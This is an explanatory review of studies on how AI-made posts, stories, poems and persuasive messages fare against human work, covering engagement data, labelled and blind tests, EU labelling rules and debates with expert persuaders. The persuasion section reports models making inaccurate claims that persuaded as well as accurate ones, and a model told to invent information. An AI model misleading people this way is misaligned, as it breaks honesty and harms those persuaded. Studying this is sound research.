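The gain from using more AI is less certain than the loss from using less. Authors who increased their AI use led those whose scores barely changed by only 3.7%. That lead fell to 0.9%, which chance could explain, when the researchers included authors with just two or three posts. The drop for authors who cut their AI use was 8% to 10% in every version of the analysis.

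Many of these authors may not have changed their habits. The median author had seven posts, and scores across all posts have a standard deviation of 0.131. If an author's posts varied that much around a fixed average, the averages of three posts and of four would typically differ by 0.131 × √(1/3 + 1/4), or 0.10, by chance alone. The actual changes had a standard deviation of 0.105. One author's posts probably vary less than posts in general, so some of the change is likely real, but much of it may be noise.

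Even so, a 0.1 rise between the two halves went with 3.8% more engagement per post, more than twice the figure for single posts. Something that changes over months, such as a growing following or a decision to take LinkedIn more seriously, could explain the difference. An author who makes that decision might also start using AI, post more often and write longer posts.

These figures are also relevant to the producer claim. Multiplying engagement per post by the number of posts shows that total engagement rose roughly 17% for the first group and fell about 2% for the group that cut its AI use. Most of the first group's gain comes from posting more. But authors who cut their AI use also posted more than before, so people can post more without using more AI.

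### The opposite result on Instagram and TikTok

Kolsquare also compared posts by the same authors, analysing more than 87,000 Instagram and TikTok posts from October 2025 to September 2026 (Pace, 2026, *Social network, i post creati con l'IA perdono fino al 24%*). In Italy, posts made with AI got 17% to 24% fewer interactions than the same authors' traditional posts. Kolsquare attributes the gap to users sensing the lack of real experience behind AI content.

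Pace does not report how Kolsquare identified the AI posts, how many there were, which tools made them, or whether the comparison controlled for topic and date. The identification method matters most. If Kolsquare used a detector that was right 90% of the time, and half the posts were AI-generated, the true penalty would be about 21% to 29%. If it relied on labels, the figures would apply only to labeled AI posts.

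Kolsquare sells software that helps brands find influencers and manage campaigns with them, so a finding that audiences prefer real people is good for its business. Its "traditional" posts probably contain some AI work too. Kolsquare's *AI in influencer marketing* reports a July 2025 survey in which 72% of creators used AI for ideas, scripts or editing text, and 34% used it to make or edit images and video. Kolsquare may therefore have compared posts with obvious AI pictures to posts with AI-written captions.

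*Do AI-Generated Images Get Fewer Likes?* (2024), an older comparison by the marketing agency NP Digital, found a difference in the same direction. Across 304 Instagram accounts that had posted both kinds of image, AI images averaged 41 likes, 38% fewer than the average of 66 for the others. The agency doesn't name the image generators, which must date from July 2024 or earlier. One very popular picture could account for the whole gap, since 5,000 likes would add 25 to the average of a set of 200.

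Researchers can remove the authors' choice by running the account themselves. Fron and Fleseriu did this in *AI versus Human Content Creation on Instagram*, posting 12 AI food pictures and 12 human-made ones on an account with 770 followers. But the sample is small. If each picture got 15 reactions, each set would total 180, and chance alone could produce a gap of about 20%, roughly the size of the one Kolsquare reports.

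### Short video

AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* covers 354 TikTok accounts that post almost nothing but AI content. Their 43,000 posts had more than 4.5 billion views, an average of about 105,000 each. The report has no comparison group of similar accounts run by people, so it can't show whether AI content gets more views. Its sample may also favor popular accounts, since investigators are less likely to notice AI accounts that nobody watches.

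The selection effect is larger in *Italian Brainrot e Inteligencia Artificial Generativa*, which covers TikTok clips of absurd AI-made characters such as Tung Tung Tung Sahur. The clips had an engagement rate above 25%, but the researchers chose characters that were already famous.

Matching each AI clip with a human-made one is a better method. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which tested whether people can tell the two apart, paired every AI clip with a human-made clip of similar topic, subject, action and look. The researchers trimmed the human-made clips to about the same length, usually 5 to 10 seconds, and removed the sound from both. They also excluded AI clips that looked artificial, so the results apply to AI video that could pass as real. They measured sharing by asking people what they would share.

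Ye, Mehta and colleagues, in *Measuring and Evaluating AI-Generated Content on TikTok*, describe a design that could deal with both famous clips and missing labels. They draw a random sample of TikTok videos and compare three signs of AI: creators' tags, the platform's labels and the output of a visual detector. They then compare views, likes, shares and comments. Their sample is in the hundreds, which is small given how much engagement varies on TikTok.

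AI can also help a video without viewers noticing. *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (2024) reports a randomised test on a short-video platform that gave some videos AI-written titles, shown in a corner of the screen where few users looked. Access to these titles raised valid watches by 1.6% and watch time by 0.9%. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to the recommender, which could match videos to viewers more accurately when the videos had titles. The AI titles were often worse than human ones.

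### Why the results differ

Kolsquare and the LinkedIn researchers both compared posts by the same people, but Kolsquare found a penalty of about a fifth for AI pictures on Instagram, while the LinkedIn researchers found a small gain for AI text. The difference in format may explain this. AI makes LinkedIn posts longer, and longer posts do well there, but an Instagram picture can't benefit from extra words. Influencers also rely on their own personality and experience, which an AI picture may undermine more than AI phrasing undermines a post about hiring.

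The platform matters even when the AI model is the same. In *Understanding user engagement with cross platform social media*, 892 people judged 30 pairs of posts, with one post in each pair written by a person and the other by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They preferred GPT-4's posts, most clearly on Facebook and less so for the shorter posts on X and Instagram. Participants were judging posts in a study rather than reacting to them in a feed, but the results fit the idea that AI text has a larger advantage in longer posts.

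How easily people can recognise AI may matter more than either. LinkedIn readers usually can't tell whether a post is AI-written, and the posts carried no disclosure. Viewers can often spot an AI picture or video, and some carry labels, which lower engagement by themselves. In Science Says' summary of research on "made with AI" labels, TikTok posts got 7% to 8% fewer likes when viewers knew AI was used. Sørensen reports in *AI labels reduce social media engagement* that the drop is largest for emotional posts. The TikTok drop would explain less than half of Kolsquare's gap.

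Whether viewers recognize AI work can reverse the result of a comparison. For example, a hypothetical creator publishes 100 posts, some with AI work that everyone notices and some with AI work that nobody notices.

| Kind of post | Number | Interactions per post |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously AI | 10 | 80 |
| AI, but nobody notices | 30 | 110 |
| Human-made | 60 | 100 |

A researcher who identifies AI posts by eye or by label will compare the first row with the other two, which average 103 interactions, and report that AI posts get 23% fewer. With a perfect detector, the same researcher would compare the first two rows with the third and report that AI posts get 2.5% more. Kolsquare's figures could come from the first kind of comparison, and the LinkedIn figures from something closer to the second.

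Platform rules can also affect how many interactions a post gets. In August 2026, Instagram announced that it would show posts from AI-generated influencers to fewer people if their accounts lacked a clear label (Bell, 2026, *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*). This could have affected at most the last month or so of Kolsquare's data. In later studies, an unlabelled AI influencer could get fewer interactions simply because Instagram showed its posts to fewer people, and outside researchers rarely have the impression counts needed to correct for that.

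## Testing preference with the maker hidden and with the maker named

People's response to a published post depends both on the post and on whether they think AI made it. An experimenter can separate the two effects by controlling what each person is told about the maker, which usually means telling some people something false.

### Crossing the true maker with the stated maker

Suppose a research team has two short texts on the same subject, one by an AI system and one by a person. The team randomly assigns each reader one of the texts, and also randomly chooses whether to say that a person or an AI wrote it. Researchers call this a two-by-two design because it pairs each true maker with each stated maker. Readers then score the text from 1 to 7.

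| | Readers hear that a person wrote it | Readers hear that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| AI text | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Human text | 4.7 | 4.1 |

The AI text scores 0.3 points higher than the human text under either label, and the AI label lowers either text's score by 0.6 points. If nobody labels the texts and readers assume that a person wrote both, the AI text scores higher, 5.0 to 4.7. If both texts carry truthful labels, the human text scores higher, 4.7 to 4.4. If the team had tested only truthful labels, it couldn't have known that the label was the whole reason for the human text's lead.

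All four combinations of actual and attributed maker occur outside the laboratory. People post chatbot drafts under their own names, and detectors and suspicious commenters sometimes mistake a person's text for AI. Which comparison to use depends on the research question.

| Question | Comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Which text do people like better, whoever made it? | Both texts under the same label | AI by 0.3 |
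| What does the AI label do? | One text under both labels | Costs 0.6 |
| Which text does better when labels are truthful? | AI text called AI, human text called human | Human by 0.3 |
| Which text does better with no labels? | Both texts with nothing said | Depends on suspicion |

The last question needs two more groups of readers, who hear nothing about the maker, because some of them will suspect AI anyway. Let *a* be how strongly readers suspect the AI text on average, from 0 to 1, and *h* how strongly they suspect the human one. If a reader who is 70% sure that AI wrote a text takes off 70% of the 0.6 points, the AI text's lead without labels is

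0.3 − 0.6 × (*a* − *h*).

When readers suspect both texts equally of being AI-made, the AI text keeps its full lead. When their suspicion is 0.7 for the AI text and 0.1 for the human text, the AI text falls behind by 0.06. The Taboola ads fit this pattern, since AI images got fewer clicks the more artificial they looked.

A label can also lower one text's score more than the other's. If the human text scored 4.5 when called AI, instead of 4.1, the label would lower the AI text's score by 0.6 points and the human text's by only 0.2. That could happen if the label prompts readers to look for signs of AI and only one of the texts contains any. Statisticians call this an interaction, and a team needs all four groups to detect it.

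### Six short stories

Sydney Sears and the psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg, of Villanova University, used this design with fiction in *Bot or not* (2026). They took three stories by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. Press accounts differ on how many each participant read. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that all 1,682 participants read six stories. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* reports that each participant read one, as does the abstract of the preprint, written when the study had 1,498 participants.

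Giving each person one story is the better design for this purpose. Someone who reads six stories with alternating labels may guess what the researchers are testing, and will also score each story against the one before it. The drawback is that generous and strict readers never score the same stories, so the test needs more people to average out their differences.

Researchers told half of the readers truthfully whether a person or an AI had written a story and told the other half the opposite, according to *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 新京报. Readers then rated the story's quality and how far it absorbed them, including how well it held their attention and how vividly they pictured it. They scored the AI stories 6% higher than the human ones on quality and 8% higher on engagement. They also scored a story about 3% higher when they believed a person had written it.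 AI stories that readers believed were written by people scored highest, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), which draws on the publisher's statement.

The AI stories' lead was larger than the drop caused by the AI label, so they would probably still be rated higher if all the stories were labeled truthfully. If the 3% drop applies equally to both kinds of story, truthfully labeled AI stories would lead human ones by about 3% on quality. The invented example has the opposite result, because the label's effect there is larger than the text's advantage.

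The test had plenty of readers but few stories. Suppose the standard deviation among competent short stories is about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale. The standard error is then 0.4 / √3, or 0.23 points, for an average of three stories, and about 0.33 for the difference between two such averages. That is as large as the 0.3-point lead in the example, and recruiting more readers wouldn't reduce it. Matching the themes helps, but a test with thirty pairs of stories and 56 readers per pair would have cost about the same and supported a much broader conclusion.

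新京报 also reports that ChatGPT produced its versions from the three human stories. If so, some of the ideas in the AI stories came from the human ones, much as the ideas in the AI ads in Hartmann and colleagues' test came from a stock photo. The preprint's abstract identifies the AI only as ChatGPT, whose underlying model OpenAI has replaced many times.

The researchers suggest that readers favour AI stories because they are clear, direct and explicit about their themes, whereas a human story may leave readers to infer its meaning. Consistent with this, researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind analysed more than 50,000 AI-generated stories and found that these over-explain their themes and tend to have tidy, single-track plots, while human stories have more morally ambiguous choices and more complicated timelines. Casual readers paid to finish one story may well find the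 AI stories' habits a relief, though 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* treats them as faults.

### Can readers tell?

Another 905 people read one human story and one ChatGPT story on the same theme and guessed which one a person wrote. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. The abstract accurately describes this as no better than chance, but the 40% result is probably worse than chance. If each experiment had about 450 people, random guessing would almost always produce a result between 45% and 55%. Readers in the 40% experiment seem to have systematically mistaken the ChatGPT story for the human one, perhaps because they assumed a person wrote the story they liked better.

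People who said they knew AI systems well were better at recognising AI prose, but people who said they knew literature well were not. Readers may therefore learn to recognise AI prose as they see more of it, and tests without labels would then gradually stop being blind. For now, ordinary readers have trouble with news as well as fiction. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that 1,054 people could not distinguish AI-written news articles from human-written ones.

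In a survey by Deezer and Ipsos, 97% of people failed a listening test that asked them to identify three tracks as AI or human. If passing meant getting all three right, someone guessing at random would fail 87.5% of the time, so the figure is less dramatic than it sounds. The result still suggests that most people can't reliably recognise AI music by ear. The test didn't measure whether they like it, which would require asking them to rate the tracks or choose which one to keep playing.

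### Earlier stories, other writers

ChatGPT stories did less well in earlier experiments. Chu and Liu, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of Communication* in September 2024, ran three studies comparing human stories with stories from the then-current version of ChatGPT. One story was about 1,100 words long and two health stories were about 480, according to Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled AI generated*. In one study, the human story absorbed readers more. In the other two, the AI and human stories were about equally absorbing, and readers mentally objected less to the AI version. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) fairly describes the AI stories as nearly as good as the human ones.

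The labels made a clearer difference. Readers rated a story lower when told that AI had written it, whether or not it had. Chu and Liu attribute the AI stories' strengths to fluent language and logical coherence, and suggest that AI's lack of lived experience may limit its storytelling.

Appel, Malecki and colleagues, in *I, ChatGPT*, used a far broader set of human stories, by 100 non-professional writers. Their 380 readers found the AI stories less absorbing. Surprisingly, ChatGPT lost to these amateurs but beat Sears and Weisberg's human authors. ChatGPT's later win may reflect better models, the choice of the three stories that represented human fiction, or differences in the instructions each team gave ChatGPT. A team could settle this by having new readers rate the AI stories from every study against one fixed set of human stories, which would cost very little because the stories already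 exist.

### Famous writers and casual readers

Readers have preferred AI writing to the work of well-known writers in several tests, though such tests should favour the human side. In 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence put eight stories of about 350 words on his blog, four by established fantasy authors and four by AI. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers couldn't reliably tell which were which and preferred the AI stories. The voters were volunteers from Lawrence's readership, so they probably read more fantasy than most people. But 350 words leave little room for the complicated timelines and moral ambiguity that distinguish human stories from AI ones.

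Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* describes experiments with a similar result for poetry, in which readers preferred AI verse to poems by writers including T. S. Eliot. One participant complained, in capitals, that Eliot's lines made no sense and didn't come from someone with feelings.

The human poems had survived decades of strict selection by critics and teachers, who reward poems that repay rereading. The experiments instead scored them by what casual readers thought after one reading. Selection helps only if the selectors and the judges want the same thing. Poems that already do well with casual readers, such as those people share online or choose for weddings, would have suited that test better. Either choice of poems is valid, but a report that AI beat famous poets should identify the judges.

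The psychologist Cameron Jones, who was not involved in the Villanova study, told reporters that AI models learn to be an "average, inoffensive and accommodating individual" who can appeal to almost anyone. If that is right, average ratings may overstate how much attention AI work would attract. Suppose every reader gives every AI story a 5, while each human story gets a 7 from 30% of readers and a 4 from the other 70%, for an average of 4.9. The AI stories have the higher average, and in a test with one story of each kind, 70% of readers prefer the AI story.

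Each reader could instead get ten stories of each kind and enough information to find the one that suits them. If tastes for different stories are independent, the chance that a reader has at least one 7 among the ten human stories is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Nearly everyone would then choose a human story, although the human average is still lower. Libraries and streaming services resemble this case more than the first, though their users can't sample everything. A blind test should therefore report the share of top scores as well as the mean, because people spend their free time on what they like most.

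### What a label costs

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest set of experiments on labels. In 16 preregistered experiments (the researchers published their plans before collecting data), 27,491 people evaluated creative writing made with ChatGPT. Only the stated author changed. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2% when readers believed AI was involved, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

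Readers also rated a text lower when told that a person had written it with AI's help, so a truthful label lowers ratings of AI-assisted work too. The researchers tried several ways to reduce this effect, and none worked. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* quotes Raj as saying that the research "does not speak to the quality" of AI work. The experiments held the text constant, so they measure only the effect of the label.

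Putting this figure into the invented example gives a close result. The AI text leads there by 5.0 to 4.7, or about 6%, the same lead that Sears and Weisberg measured on quality.

| Size of the label's penalty | AI text, truthfully labelled | Human text, truthfully labelled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, as in Sears and Weisberg's experiment | 4.85 | 4.70 | AI ahead |
| 6.2%, as in Raj and colleagues' 16 experiments | 4.69 | 4.70 | Tie |
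| 12%, as in the invented example | 4.40 | 4.70 | Human ahead |

A small change in either number reverses the winner, and both probably vary with the audience. In the Villanova experiment, people who viewed AI favourably rated the stories they believed AI had written more highly than sceptics did.

A 2024 experiment in *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* tested stories both with the maker hidden and with the maker named. Participants shared a personal story, then rated their empathy for other stories. Software chose a human story to go with each participant's own. The ChatGPT story either came from an existing collection or was a new one based on the participant's story.

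| ChatGPT story | Author | Empathy for AI story | Empathy for human story | AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a collection | Hidden | 3.83 | 4.01 | −0.18 |
| From a collection | Named | 3.61 | 4.10 | −0.49 |
| Based on the participant's story | Hidden | 4.30 | 3.96 | +0.34 |
| Based on the participant's story | Named | 4.02 | 3.93 | +0.09 |

Naming the author shifted the gap against AI by about 0.3 points for each kind of story, less than the shift of more than 0.5 in AI's favour from basing the AI story on the participant's own story. Once participants knew the author, the custom stories no longer had a statistically significant lead, but they had caught up with the human ones, which the stories from the collection never did. The advantage probably comes from personalization rather than prose quality, since an AI system can write a new story for every reader at almost no cost, which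 a human writer can't do.

Researchers sometimes save money by using language models as raters, but that would be a mistake in a labelled test. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), people favoured text labelled as human-written by 13.7 percentage points, while AI judges favoured it by 34.3 points. AI raters would therefore make the penalty for an AI label look about two and a half times as large as it is among people.

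### Ratings and behaviour

All of these penalties are in ratings, and people may keep reading a story they rate lower. Abel and Johnson (2025) tested this with 654 people in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*. Each person read part of a short story labeled as human-written or AI-written, then stated how much money and work they would give up to finish it, with real stakes. Readers rated the story lower under the AI label, but they spent as long reading it and offered as much money and work to finish it.

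Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, found something similar for pictures. They showed 2,870 British adults one news article with either a news agency's photo or a matching AI image. Some photos had a credit, and some AI images had a label. On average, demand for the outlet's newsletter differed little between versions.

One reason may be that many people paid no attention to the picture's origin, since they remembered it poorly afterwards. A label that few people notice can have only a small average effect, even if it strongly affects those who do. If 30% of readers notice a label and it makes them 12% less likely to subscribe, subscriptions fall by only 3.6%. The 3.6% is the figure a publisher needs when deciding whether to use AI pictures, because its readers will overlook labels too. A psychologist studying attitudes to AI needs the 12%, and has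 to check that people read the label, for instance by asking them about it at the end.

Labels do seem to change behaviour in other settings. TikTok posts got fewer likes when people knew about the AI, and the beauty ads that ran on Google got 31.5% fewer clicks when they disclosed it. The difference may lie in how much people have already invested. Someone halfway through a story wants to know how it ends, whoever wrote it, but a person scrolling past a banner has invested nothing and has plenty of other things to look at, so a mild dislike is enough to stop them clicking.

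If this is right, the label should matter most when people are choosing what to open and least once they are absorbed, so a study that labels items only after people have opened them will miss most of the effect. An experimenter could check this by showing one group the label on the cover and another group the label on page five, then comparing the seconds spent per showing.

### Labels that the law requires

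Since August 2026, the EU has required labels on deepfakes and on unreviewed AI text about matters of public interest. The AI Act defines deepfakes as AI images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

Much of the work in this section falls outside the duty to label. A ChatGPT short story or poem needs no label, because its purpose isn't to inform the public. An AI picture of an imaginary landscape wouldn't need one either, but an AI picture that passes for a news photograph of a real protest would. For deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the Act requires only a disclosure that doesn't interfere with enjoying the work, such as a line in a film's credits.

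The duty will therefore put some AI work into the truthful "called AI" condition and leave the rest unlabelled. If people get used to seeing labels on AI work, they may start to assume that anything without one is human-made, which could raise the scores of unlabelled AI work. In the invented example, an unlabelled AI text that readers suspect at 0.3 scores 5.0 − 0.6 × 0.3, or 4.82. If labels elsewhere lower that suspicion to 0.1, the same text scores 4.94.

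Studies that compare European with American audiences, or 2025 with 2027, will have to account for this. A fall in clicks on AI news pictures in Europe after August 2026 could come from the label, which American readers of the same pictures would not have seen. Researchers could also use the change to study the label's effect, by comparing European and American readers when a publisher runs the same AI pictures in both places.

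### Is the penalty a bias?

Il Foglio concludes from the Villanova study that it is an "aesthetic prejudice" to believe a story is worth more because of the life and hard work behind it. The argument is that readers gave the same words different scores, so the difference can't lie in the words. Most of them couldn't have recognised the author unaided, so whatever they value in human authorship is something they can't find on the page. The study with AI and human judges undermines that belief even more, because evaluators reversed their criteria when the label changed, counting the same feature of a text in its favour under one name and against it under the other.

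Dorothea Lasky, the only living poet whose work appeared in the poetry experiments, is not bothered that the AI poems did better. If readers enjoyed them, she told the *Washington Post*, "I don't care who wrote it."

The opposing view is that who made a work is part of what people value, so taking it into account isn't a bias. A forged painting is worth less than the original even if no visitor can tell them apart, and a letter from a grandmother would mean less if a chatbot had written it. Some readers also object to how companies build AI systems. Luke Kennard, who lectures in creative writing at the University of Birmingham, described AI in the *Guardian* as code based on a vast, stolen database of texts. A reader who agrees with him has a reason to want less AI writing, however good it is. Weisberg, who thinks people underestimate AI's abilities, still argues that writing has value as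 self-expression and as a way to make sense of one's experience.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* supports this view to some extent. Ratings dropped because readers thought the work was less authentic, and authenticity depends on who or what made the work. Even the reversed criteria can be sensible, since an odd phrase by a person may be a deliberate choice worth puzzling over, whereas the same phrase by a machine may be an accident.

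The effect of an AI label also depends on genre, which a general dislike of AI wouldn't predict. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) gave people short stories with and without a label saying AI had written them, in experiments with 325 and 489 participants. The label made contemporary fiction less absorbing but had a smaller effect on science fiction. Readers may care more about the author's experience when a story is set in their own world than when nobody could have lived through the events.

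A third possibility is that people read the label as a warning about quality. Someone who has watched many poor AI videos can reasonably skip the next one, even if they have no prejudice against AI and don't care who makes videos. This penalty should shrink as people see better AI work, while a preference for human makers could last indefinitely. All three explanations produce the same 6.2% in an ordinary label experiment, but they lead to different forecasts.

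Better questions and timing could help separate low expectations of AI writing from the value readers place on a human maker. Researchers could include some questions to which the maker is irrelevant, such as whether the plot was easy to follow. If the AI label lowers those scores too, readers are misjudging the text. Researchers could also reveal the author only after people finish reading, when they no longer need the label to predict quality. If the AI penalty is just as large then, low expectations during reading can't have caused it. To measure how much people value a human maker, researchers could offer two stories with truthful labels and known quality, then see how much money or time readers give up to get the human one. Abel and Johnson's result suggests that readers may give up little for a short story by a stranger.

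The effect of naming the maker would probably be larger for a writer whom readers already know. Every experiment described here either hid the human author's name or used an author with no following among the participants, which removes much of what draws people to human work. In Mark Lawrence's test, one of the losing stories was by the favourite author of the journalist who covered the test for PC Gamer. A byline alone would have drawn that journalist to the story.

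## Testing persuasion

Campaign posts, charity appeals and most advertisements compete for attention to change what people think or do. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's two-step account of persuasion, in which a person has to receive a message and then accept it. Receiving a message takes attention, and a click is often the first sign of that attention. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because researchers pay people to read the message or hold the conversation.

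### Measuring a change of mind

In the usual experiment, people rate how far they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100. Some then read a message or chat with a persuader, while a control group chats about something neutral, and everyone rates the statement again. Suppose both groups average 50 at the start. Afterwards the persuaded group averages 58. The control group averages 51, perhaps because answering a question twice makes people reconsider. The persuasion effect is the 7-point gap between the groups, even though the persuaded group moved 8 points. If the averages a month later are 54 and 51, the effect has fallen to 3 points, or 43% of the original.

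Asking people how persuasive a message seems is cheaper than measuring how much it changes their opinions, but Chen and colleagues warn that the ratings rarely track the change. They criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed the persuasion risk of its o1 model in 2024.

### Comparisons up to 2025

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI persuaders with human ones. Across 12 comparisons, AI was more persuasive by an average of 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a difference of half a point, give or take about 1.8 points.

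That average covers very different tests. About three-quarters of the variation among the 12 results reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. Five of the comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four used GPT-4, and three used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were already old when the search for studies ended in May 2025. Seven comparisons tested a single written message, including two from Chu and Liu's health stories, and five tested a live conversation.

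When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, format and topic together, AI did better against humans in conversations than in single messages. The same analysis put GPT-3 ahead of GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Its five coefficients are probably too many for 12 data points.

One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), paid people to answer a ten-question quiz correctly while chatting with a persuader, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Half of the 708 quiz takers had a human persuader who earned money for succeeding, and the other half had Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version). Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders.

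Those percentages include answers that people would have given anyway. A control group who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, so someone who ignored the persuader would still give the answer the persuader argued for on about 70% of the truthful questions and 30% of the deceptive ones, or 50% overall. Claude therefore raised agreement by about 18 points and the paid humans by about 10. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3's overall lead over the first experiment's human persuaders was small enough to be due to chance.

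### AI against expert persuaders

The human persuaders in that quiz came from an ordinary online panel. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger ones for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text with an AI or a person, and the researchers didn't tell them which. The AI models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

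The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. To prepare for a second round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have written at each point in their earlier conversations.

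| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved opinions | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online panel | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Some of the rules favored AI. The humans had to argue in writing with strangers, couldn't paste in prepared text, and couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A canvasser on a doorstep or a friend might do better. But there is strong evidence that current models are more persuasive than skilled people in text chats with strangers.

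### Facts, words or adaptation

The AI wrote 294 words per reply and sent them almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The lead seems to come from how much AI can write in the time available. But a shorter message also has room for fewer facts, so this test can't show whether the extra facts or the extra words produced the lead.

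Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on how facts affect persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. They had 76,977 UK adults chat about politics with one of 19 models, up to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. The models moved opinions by 10.6 points when told to offer facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when told only to be persuasive. Instructions to use moral appeals or deep canvassing, a method built on listening and sharing experiences, did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the eight instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the contest with experts, too, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

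The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about three to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were. The debaters may have picked their facts more carefully, or each additional fact may add less than the one before.

Claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the contest with experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when the researchers told it to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Lying itself doesn't seem to persuade people, however, because telling another model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

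Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that AI sounds more certain. Claude used more words expressing certainty, such as "completely", than the human persuaders did, and this accounted statistically for part of its lead. In the contest with experts, AI used fewer of these words than the humans and still won, so a confident style may help but isn't necessary.

Personalising messages made them only slightly more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, some models received the person's opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and party. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), GPT-4.5's donation appeals, written as social media posts, outperformed human ones whether they were personalised, generic or falsely personalised. Personalisation may do more to get a message opened, as Kapoor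 and Kumar's WhatsApp videos suggest, than to make its argument convincing.

Replying to what people say may persuade them more than knowing who they are. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points further than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.6 points. But the conversations averaged seven exchanges, so they contained more text than the message, which could explain much of the difference.

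### Repetition and time

AI's lead shrank as people had more contact with it. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point per question, leaving it about four points ahead by the tenth. The human persuaders' success rate stayed flat.

Most of Claude's decline came on the questions where it argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers resisted a false argument and stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer, their agreement with Claude afterwards fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Resisting a false argument from a human persuader made almost no difference. People may mind an AI misleading them more than they mind it repeating itself. This comparison wasn't randomised, though, and people who saw through one argument may have been more sceptical from the start.

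The effects also fade after the conversation ends. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Five to ten months after the contest with experts, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which reduced the AI's lead from 5.6 points to 1.5.

### Opinions and actions

The persuasion strategies that change the most minds don't necessarily get the most people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 ask UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Instructing the models to use facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way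 to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that combined every strategy. Across strategies, the effects on opinions and on signatures were essentially unrelated.

Unlike that study, the contest with experts included human persuaders, and one of its tests measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Claude increased the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

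### When people can ignore the message

Outside a paid experiment, a message's effect on a whole audience is

average shift = share who read it × shift among readers.

Suppose message A moves its readers 3 points but 20% of people read it, while message B moves its readers 2 points and 50% read it.

| Message | Shift among readers | Share who read it | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 points | 20% | 0.6 points |
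| B | 2 points | 50% | 1.0 points |

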